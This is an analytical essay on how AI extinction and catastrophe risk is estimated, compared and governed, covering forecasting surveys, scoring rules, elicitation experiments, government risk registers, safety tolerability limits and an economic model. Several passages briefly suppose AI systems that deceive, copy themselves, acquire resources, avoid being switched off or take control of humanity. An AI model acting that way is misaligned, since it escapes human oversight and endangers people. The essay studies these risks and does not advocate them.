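*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise, covers catastrophic outcomes rather than extinction specifically. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce it to about 12%.

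In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study's financial threshold requires none. The tournament's median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. The Delphi figures are far higher, but most of the difference could come from the definition, and none of them is an estimate of extinction risk.

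It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as though they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the same events could cause several of the outcomes at once.

The experts rated only risks in their own specialities, which they may be particularly worried about. The response rate was 20% in the two recruitment channels where Saeri and colleagues could measure it. Those channels supplied 163 of the 272 participants. Others nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than experts in general and less practised at forecasting. The study is most useful for comparing AI risks with one another and for showing how much the experts think precautions would help.

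### Whether scoring can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't tell whose extinction estimates to trust even from a long record of scored forecasts, because no scoring rule adequately penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. The Brier score, one of the most common, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If someone gives 1% to an event that has a one in a million chance and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. If they give 60% to an ordinary event and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.36, 3,600 times as much. A forecaster who is slightly better on ordinary questions could therefore exaggerate every rare risk and still get a better overall score than one who doesn't exaggerate.

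Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, F would need about a hundred million.

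These enormous numbers depend on an assumption that is easy to miss: F and G answer different questions. Luck on the ordinary ones then swamps the tiny difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and only the rare events matter. Let ε be G's 1% floor. On a rare question, F's average advantage in the Brier score is ε²/3, and the variance of that advantage is about ε³/3. The number of rare questions needed for a 95% chance that F wins is then roughly

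n ≈ 1.645² × (ε³/3) / (ε²/3)² = 8.1 / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 800 rare questions, or 80,000 questions in all. The logarithmic score gives a similar result. That is still more than anyone is likely to answer, but it is less than one ten-millionth of a trillion.

A test made up only of rare events would be much more practical for detecting exaggerated forecasts. Suppose someone forecasts 300 independent events at 1% each and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the record would be evidence that the forecasts were too high. Exaggeration can therefore be detected with a set of questions designed to find it, even though it can't be with the usual mixture.

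Smaller probabilities require more questions. Rejecting a probability p at the same level takes about 3/p questions without an event, so telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take about 30,000. The chance of at least one event among them would be 95% if the higher figure were right and 3% if the lower were. The tournament has only 38 resolved questions. A forecaster who correctly gave a 1% chance to the event in each would still have had a 68% chance of seeing none of them happen.

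Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring encourages forecasters to err on the high side. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a very small penalty for overestimating the probability of a rare event. An uncertain forecaster therefore does best by reporting the mean of the possible values, which depends mostly on the high ones. Reporting the mean isn't necessarily a bias, though. Someone who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million should give the event a probability of about 0.5%. That is also the right figure to use in a decision, for the same reason that allowing for model error raises a very small estimate. It is a problem if the forecaster has no good reason to give 1% half the weight, and scores can't be used to check this.

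Even a test with thousands of rare events would face two difficulties. The events would have to be nearly independent, but 300 questions about nuclear use by different countries in the same year are not, because one war could decide many of them. Skill at forecasting these events would also have to carry over to human extinction, which has no past cases to learn from.

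## Experiments on how people judge very small probabilities

The way someone asks about a rare event can change the answer far more than whom they ask. A striking example is a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran to accompany its 2022 tournament.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, close to the 6% that the tournament's experts gave. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed participants ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

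| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six on extinction from all causes.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which change moved the answers. Separating their effects would take four randomly assigned groups, with percentages and "1 in X" each tested with and without the examples. The institute has results for only two of these combinations.

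There are reasons to suspect both the examples and the answer format. The answers lie just beyond the example of the newborn president, as we would expect if participants used the examples as a guide. But a commenter on the institute's announcement expected the format to have a large effect even with few examples, because people are used to seeing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Many people also answer in whole percentages, and the smallest above zero is 1%, whereas the X in "1 in X" has no upper limit. A few participants may have entered a large X to express a large danger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns of a similar mistake, in which readers think a 1 in 700 chance is bigger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number.

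The gap between 5% and 1 in 15 million doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The lower one is hard to defend because it is roughly a thousand times below the rate at which hominin species died out, even before adding any risk from technology, but this doesn't show that 5% is right. Averaging the two doesn't settle the question either, because the arithmetic mean is 2.5% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000.

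The ratio between the two median answers changed much less. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have a fairly stable idea of how much AI contributes to extinction risk even if they have no stable idea of how likely extinction is, although two medians from each survey are thin evidence.

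Experts might shift less than the public. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected this because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament results give some support, since superforecasters gave very small answers even when using percentages. Their median for extinction from a natural pathogen was 0.0018%. But even a smaller shift than the public's could be large, since a factor of 100 would turn the experts' 6% into 0.06%.

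Morris (2023) described the institute's plans to study this problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with its staff. The post proposed testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the true values. This matters for policy because if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat both as 0.001%, which overstates the smaller risk a thousandfold.

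A year later, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, still said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). No published experiment appears to have given experts both formats, so we don't know how much asking for percentages affects their estimates.

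### Anchors, answer categories and named causes

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

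That is less than a doubling, on a question participants knew something about. An anchor could shift estimates of extinction risk much more, since most people have never had a reason to decide between one in a thousand and one in a billion.

A second mechanism depends on the number of possible answers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, proposes that people report a mixture of what they believe and an uninformed default, which gives every answer category the same probability:

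Report = (1 − w) × belief + w × default

With two categories the default is 50%, and with four it is 25%. The weight w measures how strongly the default pulls.

Zihlmann, an economist at the University of Fribourg, asked 101 people to estimate their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. Those who split 100% between ranking first and not ranking first gave first place 38% on average, while those who split it among all four ranks gave first place 22%. Both groups earned money only for accuracy about first place, so they had the same incentive. An even split would have given first place 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. The answers differed by 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for the even splits, which implies that people gave the even split a weight of 64%.

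If the same thing happens with extinction, even a small weight on the 50% default will raise a very low estimate a great deal. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and gives the default a weight of 2% will report 1%. With a weight of 10%, they will report 5%, the graduates' median.

But the formula can't apply unchanged to such small risks. In another of Zihlmann's experiments, where people guessed which urn a ball came from, the weight was 26%. At that weight, even a person who considered extinction impossible would report 13%, yet half of the graduates said 5% or less. Zihlmann warns that the formula may fail near 0 and 100%. The formula also can't explain the gap between the institute's two surveys, because extinction and survival were the only categories in both.

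People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Zihlmann showed this with 415 people in a Swiss prediction game for the 2022 football World Cup. One group estimated the chance that Serbia would beat or draw with Switzerland, and their average answer was 40%. The other group gave separate probabilities for a Serbian win and a draw, which added up to 53%.

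For extinction, splitting could distort comparisons between hazards even more than it distorts the total risk. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity and asteroids a 0.0001% chance, and has to divide 100% among AI, asteroids, nuclear war, disease and survival. If their answers give a weight of only 5% to the default of 20% for each, they will report about 1.1% for AI and 1.0% for asteroids, although they believe the AI risk is a thousand times larger.

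The tournament shows no sign of such a large effect. Participants gave very different answers for different hazards, and the superforecasters' estimate for all causes combined was about twice the sum of their estimates for the named causes. Splitting a risk into separate causes usually has the opposite effect. However, participants answered each question separately, and their answers didn't have to add up to 100%.

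Naming a cause can also bring it to mind. In 2024 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. When the polling company YouGov offered a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. The share for climate change was lower with a list (38%) than without one (58%), probably because most people in the YouGov poll chose about two causes instead of three, which makes the higher share for AI more notable. People may find AI extinction plausible only once someone mentions it, or they may be embarrassed to raise it themselves.

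These were separate polls, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would, and neither measured how likely people thought each cause was. Answers given as percentages also vary widely. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The institute's graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the same outcome and date.

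### An audience before and after a talk

An hour of argument had a much smaller effect than the change of format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took audience questions.

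The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 didn't move. The rise in the mean multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.3, as would evidence that is 1.3 times as likely if AI leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't.

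Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to establish a trend. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The audience had chosen to attend, and only 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Before the talk, 93% of those 89 already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening. Some people may also have felt they were expected to give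 a higher answer, even though the poll was anonymous.

Soares and Kestin adapted their question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so 70% isn't an estimate of extinction by a given date either. They also told people to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The answer ranges caused a further problem. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the same box as a person who thought it was 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%. The midpoints of the seven ranges average exactly 50%, so we would expect that mean from people who ticked boxes at random. The participants probably didn't answer at random, but their mean of 50.5% is weak evidence that they had a considered view.

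### Making answers comparable

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the same format and denominator for every hazard. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%, and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Ord's table uses several values of X, and his estimates are much easier to compare as chances in a million: 100,000 for AI, about 33,000 for engineered pandemics, 1,000 for nuclear war, 100 for natural pandemics and 1 for asteroids.

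Reference probabilities help people who have no feel for small numbers, but they can also anchor their answers. A fairer list would extend well above and well below the answers that researchers expect, with each probability 100 times smaller than the last, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. Researchers could also give half of the participants a different list. If the answers shifted with the list, readers would know to put little weight on the absolute figures.

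Ratio judgements avoid part of the difficulty. Morris describes a method from the psychology of perception in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km hits the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. If someone thinks extinction from AI over the same period is 100 times as likely, that implies a probability of about 1 in 1,200. If the same person answers 5% when asked directly, they haven't settled on an estimate. At least one answer must change, though the comparison doesn't show which.

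Stan Pinsent, a reader of Morris's post, proposed asking people first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for an exact figure. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

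Vasco Grilo proposed asking forecasters about levels of destruction between the death of 10% of humanity and extinction. He suspects that many forecasters who are asked about extinction picture the loss of 99% to 99.99% of people, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. The tournament's threshold for extinction was 5,000. Separate questions about each level would show whether people who give high estimates for extinction are actually estimating the chance of mass death short of it.

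The choice of outcome and period can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people debated AI risk at length. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included the death of half of humanity with a large loss of wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would come.

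The sceptics' answers also passed a consistency test. They gave about a 1% chance that independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%. This scenario therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is well below their total of 0.1%.

### Dividing a budget among disasters

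Even a perfectly comparable set of probabilities wouldn't tell a government where to spend its money. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent disasters, any one of which would end humanity. Let s be the current chance of surviving a disaster, v the money spent on it, and a the amount by which each dollar raises the chance of survival. Humanity has to survive every disaster, so the chances multiply:

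P(survive all) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Spending one more dollar on a disaster raises the whole product by the fraction a / (s + av). The next dollar should therefore go wherever (s + av) / a is smallest. Before any spending, this ratio is s / a. Spending on a disaster raises its ratio. Once that ratio equals the next lowest, further money should go to both disasters in amounts that keep their ratios equal.

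Under this rule, a small increase in the chance of surviving one disaster can help more than a much larger increase in the chance of surviving another. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. Raising the first chance by 5 percentage points, to 9%, makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40). Raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, makes it only 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80).

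Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans recruited online to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, telling them how likely each was and how effectively money would reduce that likelihood. On average, participants spread the money too evenly. They favoured disasters that money could do more to prevent, but somewhat less than they should have. They responded far too little to the chance of survival, by one measure about a quarter as strongly as the best solution required.

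It didn't help to restate the problem in terms of survival, or to show participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster, which is the information needed to apply the rule. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, so that they don't have to combine the figures in their heads.

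The experiments used unnamed disasters, no real money, and returns that never diminished, and Elga and colleagues want to repeat them with policymakers. The survival chances also ranged from 1% to 99%, whereas most of the risks in Ord's table are so small that s, the chance of survival, is close to one. Even on his estimate for AI, survival is 90% likely, so cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth only about 1.1 times as much as cutting a very small risk by the same amount. For these risks, the participants' main mistake would therefore make little difference, and the best way to spend money would depend almost entirely on how much it could reduce each risk.

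Ranking hazards by probability alone would be a poor guide to spending. Suppose one hazard has a 10% chance of ending humanity and another has a 2% chance, and the same sum would cut the first to 9.9% or the second to 1%. Spending it on the first would raise the chance of surviving both from 88.2% to 88.3%, while spending it on the second would raise that chance to 89.1%.

Probability still limits how much any spending can achieve, because nobody can reduce a risk by more than its full size. Eliminating Ord's entire asteroid risk, 1 in a million, would help about as much as reducing his 10% risk from AI by one part in 100,000. If the true AI risk were 1 in 30 million, the graduates' second answer, eliminating the asteroid risk would do about 30 times as much good as eliminating the AI risk.

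## Standards that governments and regulators apply to catastrophic risks

Governments have to divide money among very different disasters, usually without comparable probabilities. The United States and the United Kingdom have each tried to assess such disasters within one framework. Safety regulators have gone further and set numerical limits on risk, but they designed those limits for factories and reactors, not for human extinction.

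### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition is narrower than the usual one.

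The two agencies gave the work to RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research on six hazards. These are their main judgements:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, no figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
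| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely, over 4 °C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | 3 km object about every 10 million years | Craters and telescope observations | Steady or falling |
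| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, poor on timing and global effects | Steady or falling |

The second column can't be used to rank the risks because it mixes return periods with probabilities and covers events that would kill very different numbers of people. Over a century, a supereruption has a 0.7% chance of happening and a 3 km impact has a 0.001% chance, but neither figure is the chance of extinction. Willis and colleagues focused on consequences rather than probabilities. They compared deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They reasoned that a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt.

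Willis and colleagues mention human extinction for only two hazards in their summary of the worst consequences, large asteroids and nuclear war. For AI, they mention human disempowerment and the amplification of other risks. Two members of the team, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, later worked on RAND's 2025 study of AI, which concluded that even a war that used every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. The 2024 mention of extinction from nuclear war is best read as a possibility that the team hadn't ruled out.

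Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and more research where it isn't. This makes sense for spending on shelters or food stocks, which requires some idea of what will happen. But using the same rule to set priorities would favour well-studied hazards over dangerous ones, because the quality of evidence about a hazard is a poor guide to how large the hazard is. For example, asteroids have some of the best evidence of the six hazards and probably the smallest extinction risk.

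### The UK National Risk Register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. Unlike RAND's team, British officials give each risk a probability. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how they score 95 risks for likelihood and impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a probability below 0.2%, and a score of 5 means one above 25%. The probability applies to the next two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and to the next five years for all other risks. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm.

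Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They give this scenario a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. A failure of the drinking-water supply has the same impact score.

Those two events can share a score because the highest band in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) starts at just over 1,000 deaths. The bands appear unchanged in 2026, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same limit of 200 deaths for a "moderate" impact that year. Each band's upper limit is about five times the previous one, so the scale would need six more bands to reach the whole British population of 69 million.

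The likelihood scale is just as coarse at the bottom. A 0.2% chance in five years, repeated for a century, comes to

1 − 0.998^20 = 3.9%

An accidental extinction risk of 3% per century would therefore receive the same likelihood and impact scores as one of 1 in a billion. These scales work well for deciding how many hospital beds or generators a country needs, but they can't help assess extinction risk. The rule excluding unlikely extremes would normally remove extinction before anyone scored it.

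The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and does not place it on the matrix. It requires officials to consider how AI could make acute emergencies worse. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 chronic risks without giving probabilities, on the grounds that traditional scoring works less well for enduring, systemic problems. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and the design of biological weapons, but not loss of control over AI systems.

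In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that a separate AI risk register, held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already includes them, but he gave no likelihood. Classifying AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for job losses, which happen over years, but it fits a sudden loss of control poorly. The UK Government distinguishes acute risks from chronic ones by whether they require an emergency response, and a sudden loss of control would require one.

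### Tolerability limits in industrial safety

Risk registers help officials to prepare for events. Safety regulators have to decide whether someone may impose a risk at all, so they need a limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divided the annual risk of death to an individual into three ranges:

- Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is normally intolerable.
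- Below 1 in 1 million, it is "broadly acceptable", and regulators don't usually ask for further action.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE added a criterion for societal risk, because many deaths in one accident cause more concern than the same number of separate deaths. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

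The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a relative standard in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The commission's staff treat these goals as annual risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

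### Applying the limits to extinction

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1 million chance of ending humanity each year. Each person's risk of dying from it is also 1 in 1 million a year, which just meets HSE's "broadly acceptable" level and is twice the American goal for prompt deaths. But the expected number of deaths is

8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 a year

If a chemical plant exposed each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1 million annual risk of death, the expected toll would be one death every thousand years. Regulators can accept a risk of that size partly because so few people share it.

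The societal criterion does take account of numbers. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year are an expected 0.01 deaths a year. If the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for N deaths is

f = 0.01 / N

For 8.2 billion deaths, this gives a limit of 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 800 billion. The technology that just passed the individual test exceeds it by a factor of 820,000.

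This stretches HSE's rule far beyond its purpose. HSE set one point, at 50 deaths, for a single site whose operator can add safety systems or close the plant. Extending it to extinction multiplies the number of deaths by 164 million, and the result depends on how steeply the limit falls as deaths rise, which HSE never specified for such events. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites lower the acceptable frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to extinction, their limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths becomes about 10⁻²³ a year, nearly a hundred billion times stricter than the British result.

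Nobody could show that a new technology met either limit. If a safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the annual risk in the flawed case would still have to be below about 1 in 800 million to satisfy the British version. Ord's estimate for asteroids, a hazard most people accept without alarm, is about 8,000 times that version's limit. (The comparison only illustrates how small the number is.)

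The limits on individual risk are more useful than this exercise suggests, though mainly for large risks. An extinction risk counts towards every person's own risk of death, so a technology can fail the individual test without any added penalty for the number of victims. The table converts some estimates from earlier sections into constant annual risks and compares them with HSE's limits for the public.

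| Estimate | Equivalent annual risk | HSE's range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 10% over a century (Ord, existential catastrophe) | 1 in 950 | Intolerable |
| AI, 3% by 2100 (tournament experts, extinction) | 1 in 2,600 | Intolerable |
| A risk of 1% over a century | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| AI, 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, extinction) | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable |
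| Asteroids, 1 in 1 million over a century (Ord, existential catastrophe) | 1 in 100 million | Broadly acceptable |

Ord's figures include outcomes other than death, and the risk from AI is unlikely to be spread evenly over the period. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate, the lowest of the three for AI, is about fifty times the level at which British regulators stop asking for improvements. The operator of a plant that posed that much risk would have to show that further precautions weren't worth their cost.

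### Expected value, precaution and legal proportionality

Limits such as HSE's show whether a risk is too high, but they don't fully determine how much to spend on reducing it. The expected-value rule multiplies each outcome by its probability and compares the total with the cost. US agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 1 million means an expected 340 American deaths a year, so removing it would be worth about $4.4 billion a year to the United States alone. Removing a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be worth about $440 billion a year.

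These sums count only people alive today. Many supporters of the rule also count future generations, and Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that there could be 80 trillion more people. They also cite the political scientist Joseph Nye's complaint about a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Someone who thinks morality rests on agreements between people, or on special duties to one's own community, may give priority to those already suffering. RAND's team therefore looked for measures that people with different ethical views could support, such as making communities more resilient, which also helps in ordinary disasters.

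The expected-value rule also needs a probability, and estimates for AI vary too widely for some governments to rely on. Under the maximin rule, which needs no probability, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a precaution costs $50 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and nobody can estimate how likely the catastrophe is. The worst outcome is a $50 billion loss with the precaution and a $10 trillion loss without it, so maximin favors paying for the precaution. The expected-value rule would favor paying only if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.5%.

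Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard who advised RAND's team, has defended a limited version of maximin. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he argues that it can be reasonable when the worst case is catastrophic, its probability is truly unknown, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. Without those conditions, the rule could require ruinous spending against any disaster that someone can imagine.

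Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, can rule out every option, because forbidding something also carries risks. A ban on AI, for example, might prevent an AI takeover but delay a vaccine that could stop an engineered pandemic. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has a similar problem. If extinction is possible whether or not a government acts, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. The government then has to judge which choice makes extinction more likely, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

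Courts applying European Union law treat a measure as proportionate only if it is suitable for its aim, is the least burdensome effective option, and doesn't impose burdens out of proportion to that aim. Even an accurate estimate of a 5% risk therefore wouldn't justify a ban that failed to reduce the risk, or a ban where compulsory testing would work as well.

A court held in 2002 that EU authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, but needn't wait until a risk's reality and seriousness are fully apparent. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make livestock grow faster. The EU had banned it in 1998 because it might encourage resistant bacteria in people, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. The court upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health.

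That standard is more demanding than maximin but less demanding than Narayanan and Kapoor's position that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. It requires a scientific basis for the danger but no agreed probability. A government applying it could probably defend a reporting duty for AI developers more easily than a halt to development, because reporting is a far smaller burden and so needs weaker evidence to justify it.

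### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

Economists can ask how much extinction risk a society should accept if the same technology would also make it rich. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), models a planner who cares about human welfare and faces AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the best case, the AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, at 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, an economy reaches 87 times its original size in twenty years, compared with 1.8 times at 3%. In the bad cases, AI takes control and humanity dies out, immediately or later.

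The model makes strong assumptions, including that an AI takeover is irreversible and that energy and other inputs won't hold back growth. It also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

The main result is that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology. This can change only if the benefit of extra consumption has no upper bound, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

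A simplified calculation shows why the bound matters so much. Let a year of life at today's consumption be worth 5 units of wellbeing. The planner accepts a one-time extinction risk p if the wellbeing of a richer humanity, multiplied by its chance of surviving, exceeds today's:

p < 1 − (wellbeing today / wellbeing when richer)

If c is consumption relative to today, one formula for wellbeing is 5 + ln(c), which rises without limit. Another is 6 − 1/c, which never exceeds 6. These formulas and numbers are invented for illustration.

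| Consumption relative to today | Highest acceptable risk, no upper bound | Highest acceptable risk, upper bound of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 9% |
| 10 times | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 58% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 17% |

Under the first formula, a large enough increase in wealth justifies almost any risk of human extinction, but under the second no increase does, because people who already live well gain little from a thousandth doubling of their income.

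The acceptable risk falls much further if it recurs every year. Suppose humanity faces an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 without AI and so can expect to last 10,000 years. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year from 5 to 6 units, or by 20%. To keep total value from falling, the expected future can shrink by no more than a sixth, so the annual risk can rise only to 1.2 in 10,000. If the planner discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, the annual risk can rise by 0.2 percentage points, about a hundred times as much. The choice of discount rate can therefore matter as much as the estimate of extinction risk.

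Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found in a similar model in 2024 that people should accept much more extinction risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as raising their incomes, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does.

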